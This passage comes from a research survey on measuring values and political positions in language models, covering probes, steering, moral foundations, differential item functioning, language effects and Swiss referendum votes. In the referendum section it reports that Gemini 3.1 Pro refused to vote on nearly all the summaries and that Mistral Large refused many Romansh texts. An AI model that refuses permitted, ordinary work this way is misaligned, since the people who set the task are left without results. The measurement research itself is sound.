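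*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) used a probe and steering to test a scale inferred from choices. The researchers had a model choose between pairs of tasks, fitted one utility score per task, and trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. On new tasks, predicted and fitted scores correlated at 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B. A probe trained on text embeddings did worse, so the wording of the tasks didn't explain all of the accuracy. In Gemma, the researchers then shifted the activations for one task up along the probe's direction and those for the other task down. Depending on the sign of the shift, the model chose the first task about 1 percent or 99 percent of the time. Shifts along random directions had no effect.

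This is good evidence that a scale inferred from choices can match something that drives those choices. But the scale describes one model's general preference for some tasks over others, whereas the dimensions in a judgment matrix describe how models differ.

Interventions can also fail for technical reasons. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) built each steering direction from a single contrast pair. Steering flattened the models' whole moral profile instead of changing the intended part.

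### Moral foundations: separate directions that overlap

Moral foundations theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty as a later addition. It predicts that these concerns form two groups, one that protects individuals (care, fairness, liberty) and one that binds communities (loyalty, authority, sanctity). Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the six concerns in three OLMo models, open models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Each moral sentence had a neutral counterpart of similar length, structure and topic.

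In the smallest model, the six directions had an average cosine of 0.26, so they were distinct but shared a component. Six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, averaged only 0.013 when tested in the same way. This comparison depended on matching, because the non-moral average rose to 0.53, higher than the moral one, when those concepts were all contrasted with one common set of neutral sentences. Reblitz-Richardson did not test emotional sentences without moral content, so the shared component may reflect emotional content rather than morality.

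A program that grouped the moral sentences by their activations, without seeing the labels, didn't recover the theory's categories. Agreement between its groups and the six foundations peaked at 0.032, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The directions didn't form the two predicted groups either. Care and sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups, were the most consistent pair. The evidence against the two groups is weak, though, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could never give a p-value below 0.10.

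Because the directions overlap, training that pushes a model one unit along the care direction also moves it about 0.26 units along a typical other foundation. Models that differ in one moral concern should therefore tend to differ slightly in the others. If their positions on the six foundations also correlated at 0.26, the first component would account for 38 percent of the variation, compared with 17 percent for unrelated foundations. We might then find one broad moral dimension in a judgment matrix and several weaker ones that don't match the theory's labels, even though every model distinguishes care from fairness. Researchers looking for the foundations themselves would do better to assign documents to them in advance, as Stewart and colleagues did with types of harmful request.

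This prediction is tentative because the cosines come from inside single models, and developers may train several concerns together or trade one off against another. Real documents also mix concerns. When Reblitz-Richardson built directions for dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, only about 12 percent of each direction lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4 percent for unrelated pairs. Some of the rest probably reflects the dilemmas' narrative style, but adding up scores for separate foundations may miss much of what a model represents about a complicated bill.

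*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that such directions affect answers. The study covered 14 models, half of them trained as assistants, and built directions for five foundations from about 200 short scenarios each. Steering a model along a direction changed the matching questionnaire score almost linearly in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. It also shifted answers about Schwartz's values and political ideology in the ways human psychology would suggest. The directions were a rougher guide to the content of ordinary documents, in this case human-labeled Reddit posts. In the model with the clearest separation before assistant training, a post about a given foundation scored higher than a comparison text about 66 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent.

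### Schwartz's values, with and without a prompt

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* examines whether a value has the same internal basis when a model expresses it unprompted as when it does so on instruction. The researchers collected answers to 26,334 real user questions, once with no instruction and once with a prompt to prioritize one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini marked which answers expressed the value. For each value, the researchers used the difference in means to compute an intrinsic (unprompted) direction and a prompted one, then calculated an axis that the two share and an axis along which they differ.

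In Qwen 2.5 7B, two principal components explain 72.5 percent of the variance among the ten shared axes, compared with about 22 percent for ten unrelated directions. On the resulting map, the values form clusters consistent with Schwartz's four broad groups, but the axes of difference don't reproduce his structure. As with the map made from text embeddings, the clusters may come from how the values are related in meaning, so they don't show which values the model prioritizes.

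Averaged over five languages, steering with the intrinsic directions raised questionnaire scores by 1.74 points on a six-point scale, and steering with the prompted directions raised them by 2.21. After the researchers removed the part each direction shared with its counterpart, the gains fell to 0.47 and 1.62. Prompting therefore seems to add something beyond the value itself. The added part pointed in a similar direction for all ten values, and steering along it also made the model follow instructions about grammatical gender in translations more closely.

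In studies that use prompts to create respondents, some models may follow their assigned roles more closely than others. A dimension that looks like concern for tradition could then partly reflect how closely models follow the prompt. Repeating the analysis on rows produced without these prompts would help to separate the two.

### When one kind of good affects another

A model may also mix up different ways in which a text can be good. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) took 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral and wrote four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set, they kept the grammar correct and added a cheap or expensive object to the scene, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05).

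Several models confused moral value with other kinds of value. On a scale from −10 to 10 for grammar, Qwen 2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects. The table shows how the models' grammar and price ratings correlated with people's moral ratings and with the correct standards, which were human grammar ratings and retail prices.

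| Model | Grammar: with morality | Grammar: with correct standard | Price: with morality | Price: with correct standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Interventions suggest that the model's moral representation caused some of this. When Cho and colleagues changed the activity along Qwen's moral direction, the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ordinary ablation had not worked reliably, so they subtracted the component twice, which turns a score of 3 into −3 instead of 0. The result therefore shows that the direction affects price ratings, but it doesn't show what would happen if the moral information were absent.

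Moral content distorted ratings of grammar and price, but grammatical errors barely changed moral ratings. The study therefore doesn't show that bad writing makes a model judge an action more harshly. But accepting or rejecting a whole document is a broader judgment, and other evidence suggests that style can influence it.

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rewrote 504 research papers in different styles and had six models review them. More confident wording strongly and consistently affected the models' evaluations. Wording typical of native or non-native English writers had a smaller effect that varied between models.

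Differences in how much models penalize clumsy writing may distort a dimensional analysis more than a larger penalty that all models share. If every model penalizes it equally, clumsy documents get higher thresholds but the models keep their relative positions. If only some models penalize it, writing quality can become a dimension. Suppose government lawyers wrote most of the proposals for more surveillance and volunteers wrote most of the proposals against it. Models that penalize clumsy writing would reject more of the volunteers' proposals, which could look like tolerance of surveillance in the analysis.

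### A control with matched texts

To separate the two explanations, researchers can write four versions of each proposal: more or less surveillance, in polished or clumsy prose. They estimate the models' positions from other documents, hold those positions fixed, and then estimate a discrimination for each version. Holding the positions fixed prevents the four near-copies from shaping the scale. Invented results might look like this:

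| | Polished | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| More surveillance | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Less surveillance | −0.9 | −1.3 |

Switching from less to more surveillance raises the discrimination by 2.4, while polishing the prose raises it by 0.4, so the dimension is mostly about surveillance, with some influence from writing quality. If it were only about writing quality, both polished versions would have positive discriminations and both clumsy ones negative.

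The rewriting must leave the proposal unchanged. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 follow detailed rules about what to preserve, and checked the results with several automatic measures. Their low-confidence rewrites contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and scored lowest for factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1. Hedging is especially risky in a bill, because changing "must" to "may" changes the law. People should confirm that both versions would have the same legal effect. Using a second rewriting model would also guard against results that reflect respondents' preference for the first model's style.

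### What agreement would show

After controlling for differences in the writing, researchers can compare the dimension with a direction in the model's internal representations. They would build the direction from separate contrast pairs, score each document along it, and check whether the scores predict the documents' discriminations better than text embeddings do. Better predictions would show that the model represents the feature that divides the respondents, but not that the feature affects the verdict.

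Steering is a stronger test. In the invented table at the start, Model D accepts only cameras in railway stations. If the dimension and the direction match, pushing D further along the direction should make it accept number-plate readers next, then face recognition, then access to phone records, in the order of their thresholds. The size of the effect should also depend on each document's discrimination. If the push raises D's position by one unit, the log-odds of acceptance should rise by 2 for a document whose discrimination is 2, and fall by 1 for a proposal to remove cameras whose discrimination is −1.

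This pattern would distinguish a value from a general tendency to accept documents. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes a common assumption that the log-odds of a preference depend on a weighted sum of the activation's components. Under that assumption, a fixed change to the activation shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every document, including the proposal to remove cameras, just as a general tendency to accept would.

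If the steering test succeeded, and random directions failed it, we would have good evidence that the direction can cause the pattern of verdicts in Model D. This would come much closer to meeting Borsboom's condition than a good statistical fit does. We still wouldn't know whether the direction explains the difference between Models A and D, because training could have changed A's verdicts in some other way. Versions of one model before and after further training are easier to compare, since they usually share internal coordinates. No published study appears to have run the steering test on judgments of documents.

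### Why a mismatch wouldn't refute the dimension

The models may differ in how strongly a signal affects their verdicts rather than in the signal itself. Two models could represent surveillance equally clearly, but that signal might lead only one of them to reject a document. Yu and colleagues found differences of this kind between versions of the same model. Assistant training raised the average effect of steering from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral 7B but cut it to between a quarter and a half of its earlier size in the Qwen models.

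An inferred dimension may also match a direction in the model only weakly because the researchers measured the direction badly. Reblitz-Richardson built directions for the same six foundations from two sets of texts, and the cosine similarity between the two directions for each foundation was only 0.07 to 0.21. These figures are low partly because one set had just five texts per foundation.

A parameter estimated from many models' answers may also be hard to predict from any one model's activations. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes to predict the item response difficulty of mathematics problems. The best correlation was 0.88 for difficulties estimated from people's answers and 0.58 for those estimated from language models' answers. The two sets contained different problems, but *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found a similar gap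 using the same activations for both kinds of difficulty. Thresholds estimated from models' verdicts could be just as hard to find inside a single model, even if they predict new verdicts well.

Finally, the internal score and the behavior may come from different kinds of text. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) scored 84 test prompts along a direction from earlier work on Llama 3.1 8B that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. Nearly all the prompts scored slightly on the Republican side, but the assistant's open-ended answers were balanced. The prompts included questions with no obvious politics, such as how to cook a steak, so the offset may reflect only the difference between tweets and prompts. Tam also argues that a model forced to agree or disagree can appear to lean left because it can't give a balanced answer. A fair comparison would therefore measure the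 activations on the same documents the model judges, under the same instruction, just before it gives its verdict.

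## Differential item functioning: documents that work differently for different groups

An item response model gives each document one threshold and one discrimination for all respondents. This assumption fails if a document's threshold is higher for one developer's models, or lower when models read it in French. Test designers have long looked for such items, because a question that is harder for one group than for equally able members of another makes a test unfair. In a study of values, such a document may be the most interesting result, since it can point to something that one developer trained its models to do.

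### A higher acceptance rate is not enough

Suppose 40 models from developer A and 40 from developer B judge a proposal for face recognition at stadiums, and 26 of A's models and 14 of B's accept it. The proposal may still work the same way for both groups. Suppose models with a low tolerance of surveillance accept it 25 percent of the time and models with a high tolerance accept it 75 percent of the time, whoever built them. If A has 32 high-tolerance models and 8 low-tolerance ones, and B has the reverse, the expected numbers of acceptances are 26 and 14.

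Test theory calls a real difference in position between groups "impact". *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome* (2024) separates it from differential item functioning (DIF) by asking what would happen with other items. Impact shows up again in a new set of items that measure the same thing, whereas DIF depends on the particular items in the test. An item has no DIF if

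P(accept | position, group) = P(accept | position),

so that group membership adds no information once we know the position. Measurement invariance requires this of every item.

DIF can be a constant shift. If a document has a discrimination of 1 for both groups but a threshold of 0 for A's models and 1 for B's, the log-odds of acceptance differ by 1 at every position. DIF can also change with position. Suppose the threshold is 0 for both groups, but the discrimination is 2 for A's models and 0.5 for B's. At position −1, A's models accept 12 percent of the time and B's 38 percent. At position 1, the figures are 88 and 62 percent. The two groups may have the same overall acceptance rate, but a verdict from one of A's models is much stronger evidence of its position than a verdict from one of B's.

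### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The Mantel-Haenszel test compares models only with others in the same band of positions. In this invented example, each developer has 20 models in each band.

| Band | A accepts | A rejects | B accepts | B rejects | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| High | 18 | 2 | 15 | 5 | 3 |

In the low band, the odds of acceptance are 10/10 = 1 for A and 5/15 = 1/3 for B, which gives an odds ratio of 3. To combine the bands, multiply A's acceptances by B's rejections in each one, divide by the number of models in the band, and add up the results. Then do the same with A's rejections and B's acceptances, and divide the first total by the second:

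(10 × 15/40 + 18 × 5/40) / (10 × 5/40 + 2 × 15/40) = 6/2 = 3.

A common odds ratio of 1 would mean no constant shift. Here the ratio is 3, so the odds of accepting the document are three times as high for A's models as for B's models with similar positions. Even with 80 models, this is only modest evidence of a shift, because the usual significance test gives a p-value of 0.04, or 0.08 with the standard correction for small counts.

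The test can miss DIF that changes direction between bands. If A's models accepted 15 times in the high band and B's accepted 18 times, the odds ratio there would be 1/3. The common odds ratio would fall to 1.29, even though the groups differ substantially in both bands. Wide bands are also a problem, because A's models may rank higher than B's within the same band.

Logistic regression avoids bands by using the position itself:

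log-odds of acceptance = α + βθ + γG,

where G is 1 for A's models and 0 for B's. The coefficient γ is the constant shift, and in the example it is 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. Adding a term δ × θ × G lets the shift grow or shrink with position.

### Matching on a score that contains the suspect documents

Both methods need a position for each model, which is usually estimated from the same documents that are being tested. Suppose the models of developers X and Y all have position 0 and judge ten proposals, each with a threshold of 0 and a discrimination of 1. These models would accept five proposals on average. But X has trained its models to be wary of biometric data, which lowers their log-odds of accepting the three proposals that involve it by 2. X's models therefore accept each of those three 12 percent of the time and accept 3.9 of the ten on average, so their estimated position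 is about −0.47 instead of 0.

A researcher who matches on this score compares X's models with models from Y whose true position is −0.47. X's models accept the seven ordinary proposals 50 percent of the time, and the matched models accept them only 39 percent of the time. All seven proposals therefore seem to favor X, although they work identically for both developers. The estimated shift on the biometric proposals also shrinks, from 2 to 1.53.

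The remedy is to match on anchors, items that the researcher assumes work the same way in both groups. Matching on the seven ordinary proposals gives the right answer here. The verdicts alone can't justify that choice, though, because they would be just as probable if X's models were two units less tolerant of surveillance and unusually willing to accept the seven ordinary proposals. Most procedures in effect treat the majority of items as anchors, which is reasonable if only a few items have DIF.

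When researchers don't know which items to trust as anchors, they can choose them in stages, a process known as purification. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) starts with all the items and estimates how strongly each one favors particular model families. It keeps the half with the smallest effects as anchors, estimates the effects again using only those anchors, and runs three such rounds. It chooses the anchors using models uploaded by half of the accounts and scores models uploaded by the other half, so an account's models never influence the anchors used to score them.

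### Refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models

Stewart and colleagues tested the same HarmBench refusals that had needed more than one dimension for differential item functioning. They compared only developers with at least eight models, which left 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands for the Mantel-Haenszel test and used logistic regression as a check.

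The cutoffs come from 5,000 tables simulated from the fitted item response model, with no difference between developers. The strict cutoff is set so that only 5 percent of the simulated tables had any item whose statistic exceeded it. The lenient cutoff applies to each item separately, so it should flag about 5 percent of items by chance, or 20 of the 398.

| Matching score | Strict cutoff, Mantel-Haenszel | Strict cutoff, logistic | Lenient cutoff, Mantel-Haenszel |
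|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 13 | 17 | 94 |
| Separate scores for direct, contextual and copyright requests | 1 | 2 | 50 |

When the researchers use three separate scores, nearly all the flags disappear under the strict cutoff. Under the lenient cutoff, the number of flags falls less, to 50, which is still well above the 20 expected by chance. That excess is uncertain because related items tend to be flagged together, but it suggests that some milder differences remain.

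Comparing closed and open models gave no strict flags under any of the scores. The 48 closed models passed 77.6 percent of the items on average and the 33 open models passed 50.7 percent, so the difference looks like impact with little DIF. The absence of flags is weaker evidence if the two groups overlap little, because a band that contains only one group adds nothing to the test. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had almost equal averages, at 86.6 and 88.9 percent, but differed on particular items.

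Combining different dimensions in one score could explain the 13 flags. Suppose a test has equal numbers of direct and copyright requests. X's models refuse 90 percent of the direct requests and 60 percent of the copyright ones, while Y's refuse 70 and 80 percent. Both refuse 75 percent overall, so a single score treats them as equal, and items are flagged because X's models refuse more direct requests and Y's refuse more copyright ones. Scoring each dimension separately removes the flags, because X's models are higher on one dimension and lower on the other. The original flags would then be false alarms, since each item works the same way for both developers when their models are matched on the dimension it measures.

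Matching on the narrower scores could also have hidden real differences in how the developers treat particular kinds of request. If Y trains its models to handle all copyright requests in its own way, that policy changes the models' copyright scores, and matching on those scores hides the difference. Stewart and colleagues say their analysis can't rule this out.

These explanations overlap when a policy covers an entire topic, because the same answers can count as DIF on a broad dimension or as a different position on a narrow one. If a policy covers only part of a topic, matching models within that topic should still leave some items flagged. Cybercrime may be an example. When the researchers matched models separately within seven topics, 2 of the 67 cybercrime items remained flagged under the Mantel-Haenszel test and 4 under logistic regression.

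The scoring could also have caused the flags. One of the two judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o, may have rated refusals in OpenAI's usual style differently from refusals in Anthropic's.

### Differences between families in larger samples

Zheng and Yang tested whether differences between model families persist after accounting for many dimensions of ability. They used right and wrong answers on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, with 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark. The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. The procedure used 8 to 128 dimensions, depending on the benchmark.

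Some family effects remained. Among the items in the top fifth for effect strength in one half of the accounts, 32 to 39 percent were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. Zheng and Yang caution that unmeasured differences in ability may still explain part of this.

The effects hardly changed the overall rankings, but they mattered for models with similar scores. Zheng and Yang rescored pairs of models from different families whose scores differed by at most one percentage point, using only the items with the smallest family effects. On four of the five benchmarks, 31 to 47 percent of the pairs changed order, compared with 11 to 25 percent for random selections of the same number of items. On WinoGrande, the fifth, the selection made no difference beyond chance. If documents behave similarly, a small gap between two developers' assistants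 on a surveillance scale could depend on which proposals the researcher included.

### Languages as groups

The groups can also be languages, with one row per model in each language. Matching matters here too, because a model is often less capable in one language than in another.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* estimated separate difficulties for translated versions of the same questions, using about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The researchers put the languages on one scale by using the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors. Of the remaining questions, an average of 48.3 percent of the mathematics problems and 31.8 percent of the MMLU questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. If we count all the anchors as unaffected, the shares of all questions are about 36 and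 24 percent. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69 percent, and tied with Telugu for the highest on mathematics, at 63 percent.

Difficulty rankings correlated at about 0.5 on average between pairs of languages, and discrimination rankings at only about 0.1. Random error doesn't seem to be the main reason discriminations transferred so poorly, because estimates from two halves of the models agreed well within each language. Such poor transfer would be a serious problem for naming dimensions, since the documents that discriminate most in English might not do so in Swahili. Difficulties were also less consistent across languages for subjects such as the humanities and business than for science and medicine, and documents about values are probably closer to the humanities.

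Measured political positions also change with language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a political questionnaire, to five models in English, Spanish and French. On the economic axis, where lower numbers are further left, GPT-3.5 moved from −5.65 in English to −0.87 in French, while Qwen 2.5 barely moved. Depending on the axis and language, four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order relative to English, although some of those pairs were nearly tied.

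Poor translation doesn't explain most of these shifts. Thirteen of them didn't depend on just a few statements, and twelve of those thirteen held up when the researchers replaced the official Spanish and French versions with independent machine translations. Other questionnaires may give more stable results. The paper cites a study that tested six models on 239 statements from voting advice websites and found very few differences among five European languages.

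A model's position can differ between two languages without any measurement failure. If GPT-3.5 gives more right-wing answers to every economic statement in French, it has a different position in French, but if a few statements cause the change, those statements probably work differently in the two languages. Between English and Spanish, the five most affected of the 18 economic statements produced 57 percent of the total change across the five models, which suggests some differential item functioning. Five models were too few to match respondents and test individual statements.

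The same distinction applies to *AIPsychoBench* (2025), which gave psychological questionnaires to models in eight languages. On 43 of 112 subscales, scores in other languages differed from English scores by 5 to 20.2 percent. Contreras describes deviations of this size as violations of measurement invariance, but they could also be impact. The next section covers verdicts on Swiss referendum texts, which are closer to judgments of documents than questionnaire answers are.

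### People and models as groups

Personality tests have mostly failed to show measurement invariance between people and models. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a standard test of five personality traits to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, each playing 100 short personas. People's answers separate the items into five groups, one for each trait. None of the models' answers showed this structure.

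The researchers could not run the usual formal test of invariance because the factor model must first fit each group on its own, and it didn't fit the language models. The test checks whether a factor model shared by both groups fits worse when the loadings, which show how strongly each item reflects a trait, must be equal across groups. Stricter versions also require equal intercepts and error variances. With three subscales per trait, the comparative fit index was 0.90 for people and at most 0.55 for GPT-4, against a usual standard of 0.95. With a single factor per trait, the fit was about equally poor for people (0.79) and GPT-4 (0.78), so part of the problem lies in the questionnaire itself.

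In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) give the example of the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", whose loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 for 470 people and 0.25 for GPT-4. The trait therefore accounted for 36 percent of the variance in people's answers and 6 percent in GPT-4's. The comparison is weak evidence because the GPT-4 figure reflects only random variation between 100 runs of one model.

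Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, avoid this difficulty by comparing 56 different models with one another and 20,993 people with one another. Their questionnaire contains forward items, such as "I worry about things", and reverse items, such as "I keep my cool". A real trait pushes answers to the two kinds in opposite directions, while a habit of agreeing pushes them in the same direction. The covariance between a respondent's average answers to forward and reverse items therefore equals

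variance of the habit − variance of the trait.

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. Across the five traits, response habits accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people and 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models. All the model correlations remained positive after excluding five models that gave the same answer to every item. The ten proprietary models showed weaker response habits than the open models, but stronger ones than people. The same high score on forward items could therefore reflect anxiety in a person and a preference for high numbers in a model.

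*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that even human groups from different cultures often fail invariance tests, so a model's failure is weak evidence of how well it imitates human personality. This is a reasonable objection to using invariance to judge realism, but it doesn't make the scores comparable. Comparisons between human groups that fail the tests are doubtful for the same reason.

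Partial invariance may be enough for some purposes. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people with models given data about real individuals and told to imitate them. In one comparison, five of the eight items for one trait had significantly different loadings. The other three could be candidate anchors, although a nonsignificant difference doesn't prove that an item works identically across groups.

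Researchers can also use DIF methods to learn from mismatches between people and models. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues used them in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* to find test questions that work differently for students and chatbots. Aldahoul and colleagues placed legislators and language models on one scale, so a researcher could similarly look for bills on which models vote differently from legislators with the same estimated position.

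### Small groups

Splitting eleven Anthropic models into three bands leaves about four per band, so one changed answer can alter an odds ratio substantially. With groups of 21 and 11 models, the log odds ratio has a standard error of about 0.74 for an item that both developers' models pass about half the time. After an ordinary correction for testing 398 items, the odds ratio would have to be roughly 17 to be significant, which is about the difference between a pass rate of 80 percent for one developer and 20 percent for the other. Items that nearly every model passes need even larger odds ratios. The strict test can therefore detect only very large differences, and finding none is weak evidence that the two developers' models treat an item alike.

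The models in each group are also related to one another. Stewart and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the number of items they flagged when using the overall score.

Estimating one average shift for a group of documents, such as twenty proposals that involve biometric data, takes far less data than estimating a separate shift for each document. The researcher has to choose the group before looking at the verdicts, because twenty documents picked for having the largest gaps will always appear to show a shift.

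### What a flagged document can show about a developer's policy

A flag shows that something other than the estimated position affects the verdict, but it doesn't identify the cause. Zheng and Yang paired 250 items that had strong family effects in both halves of their data with similar items that didn't. Two language models, not told which kind each item was, labeled its features. None of the ten yes-or-no features reliably separated the two kinds. Even an effect that replicates may therefore have no recognizable theme, at least in knowledge and reasoning tests. Effects in policy documents may be easier to interpret, since developers train their models on rules about particular subjects.

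Suppose several flagged proposals mention face recognition, and X's models accept them less often than matched models from Y. The researcher can write new pairs of proposals that differ only in the technology, such as stadium entry by face scan and by printed ticket. If an aversion to biometric data explains the gap, the gap should appear for the face scans but not for the tickets. It should reverse for proposals that reduce the use of face scans, with X's models accepting them more often than Y's. A general tendency to reject proposals wouldn't produce that reversal.

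Evidence from outside the matrix can then connect the shift to a policy. The developer may have published a rule about biometric data, or the shift may first appear in the release after a change in training. Without such evidence, we can't rule out that a consistent shift is an accidental effect of the training data.

Removing flagged documents makes comparisons on the remaining scale fairer, but it can also remove the value the study set out to find. If the study is about privacy, wariness of biometric data belongs in the results, perhaps as a separate dimension. If the study ranks developers on general tolerance of surveillance, researchers can calculate the ranking with and without the flagged documents and treat two models as tied if their order changes.

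## Whether a measured position holds in another task

The groups in a test of differential item functioning can also be two tasks, such as answering a questionnaire and voting on a bill. A position can carry over between tasks in two ways, and one can happen without the other. The models as a group may stay at the same level, or they may keep their order, so that the model most tolerant of surveillance in one task is also the most tolerant in the other. Psychologists call keeping this order rank-order stability. Ipsative stability means that one respondent's values keep the same order of priority. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) applied both ideas to 21 language models. The studies below all compare one set of answers or choices with another, never with actions.

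### From a policy questionnaire to referendum texts

Swiss citizens vote on several national proposals a year and receive an official booklet about each one. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) used these booklets to test whether a model's questionnaire answers predict its votes. The questionnaire came from Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates, and has 75 policy questions, most with four possible answers from "yes" to "no". Barmettler compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of parliament from six parties.

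Nine leading models then voted yes or no on 48 proposals from 2021 to 2026, in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Barmettler compared these votes with the parties' official recommendations. The main analysis uses short German summaries without arguments for or against. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98 percent of these summaries, which left eight models in that analysis.

On the questionnaire, all 66 models clustered tightly to the left of parliament's center. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Eight of the models also voted on referendum texts. For these eight, the rank correlation between a party's place from left to right and a model's agreement with it averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendum texts, and it rose for every model. On the referendum texts, agreement usually peaked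 at The Centre, a party in the middle of the scale. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more often than with The Centre on the questionnaire, but 22 points less often on the referendum texts.

The order of the models didn't carry over either. A model's left-right position on the questionnaire correlated at −0.25 with its direction on the referendums, measured as its agreement with the Social Democrats minus its agreement with the People's Party (p = 0.55). This is much weaker evidence than the change in level. With only eight models, the 95 percent interval for the true correlation runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.6, so the questionnaire could still be a fairly good predictor. The models' questionnaire positions were also less spread out than those within four of the six parties. With so little spread, small errors can scramble the models' order and make a real relationship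 hard to detect.

Two of the eight models voted no almost every time. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8. The political direction of a proposal made little difference. Grok rejected 91 percent of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94 percent of those where yes was the conservative vote. Mistral rejected 78 and 88 percent, respectively. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that always votes no will seem closer to the center or the right whatever its views.

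Barmettler interprets these votes as an aversion to change. A yes to a Swiss proposal nearly always means changing the law, so the votes could also reflect a preference for the word "no". Asking the models whether they would reject each proposal, as in Huang's test of moral dilemmas, would help separate the two explanations. The results by language make a general aversion to change a less convincing explanation for Mistral's votes.

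| Model | Same vote in all languages | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
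| Mistral Large | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Mistral rejected most proposals in German and accepted most of the ones it answered in Romansh. It refused to answer 42 percent of the Romansh texts, but counting every refusal as a no would still give it a yes rate of about 48 percent. Grok's consistency is less informative because a model that nearly always votes no will nearly always repeat its vote. After correction for multiple tests, only Llama and Mistral showed significant differences between languages.

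### What else could have moved the agreement?

The change from four options to two may explain part of the shift. Merging the options can reverse the direction of agreement, although Barmettler argues that it can only lower agreement. Suppose a model answers "rather yes" to two questions. Party X answered "rather no" to both, while Party Y answered "rather yes" to one and "no" to the other. Barmettler's score for the questionnaire, which uses squared differences, gives X 75 points and Y 72. If the only options are yes and no, X agrees with the model on neither question and Y agrees on one. A reversal in all eight models seems too consistent to come from this alone, but recoding the questionnaire answers as yes or no would show how much it contributes.

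The models may also have seen the results of past votes in training. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of citizens on 47 of the 48 proposals. Barmettler checked whether models did worse on votes held after their release and found no significant drop, but the test was weak. Command A matched 80 percent of the earlier results and 75 percent of the later ones, and Llama matched 75 and 62.5 percent. Each had only eight later votes, so a single vote changes the later rate by 12.5 points.

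Barmettler adds that remembering results wouldn't determine which party a model agrees with, but a model that copies the results will agree most with the party that was most often on the winning side, which in Switzerland is usually one near the center. Scoring the results as if they were a model's votes would show how strongly memory alone favors The Centre. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because some models matched only 60 to 73 percent of the results and their agreement moved in the same direction.

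The study gives good reason not to assume that a model with a left-leaning questionnaire score will cast left-leaning votes on actual proposals. It does not establish why the scores and votes differ, and it provides little evidence on whether the questionnaire can rank models by how they will vote.

### The same choice inside another writing task

Questionnaires and referendum texts differ in content, format and length. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) kept the choices the same and changed only the surrounding task. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no writing task. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each could reason for up to 768 tokens (words or word fragments) before choosing.

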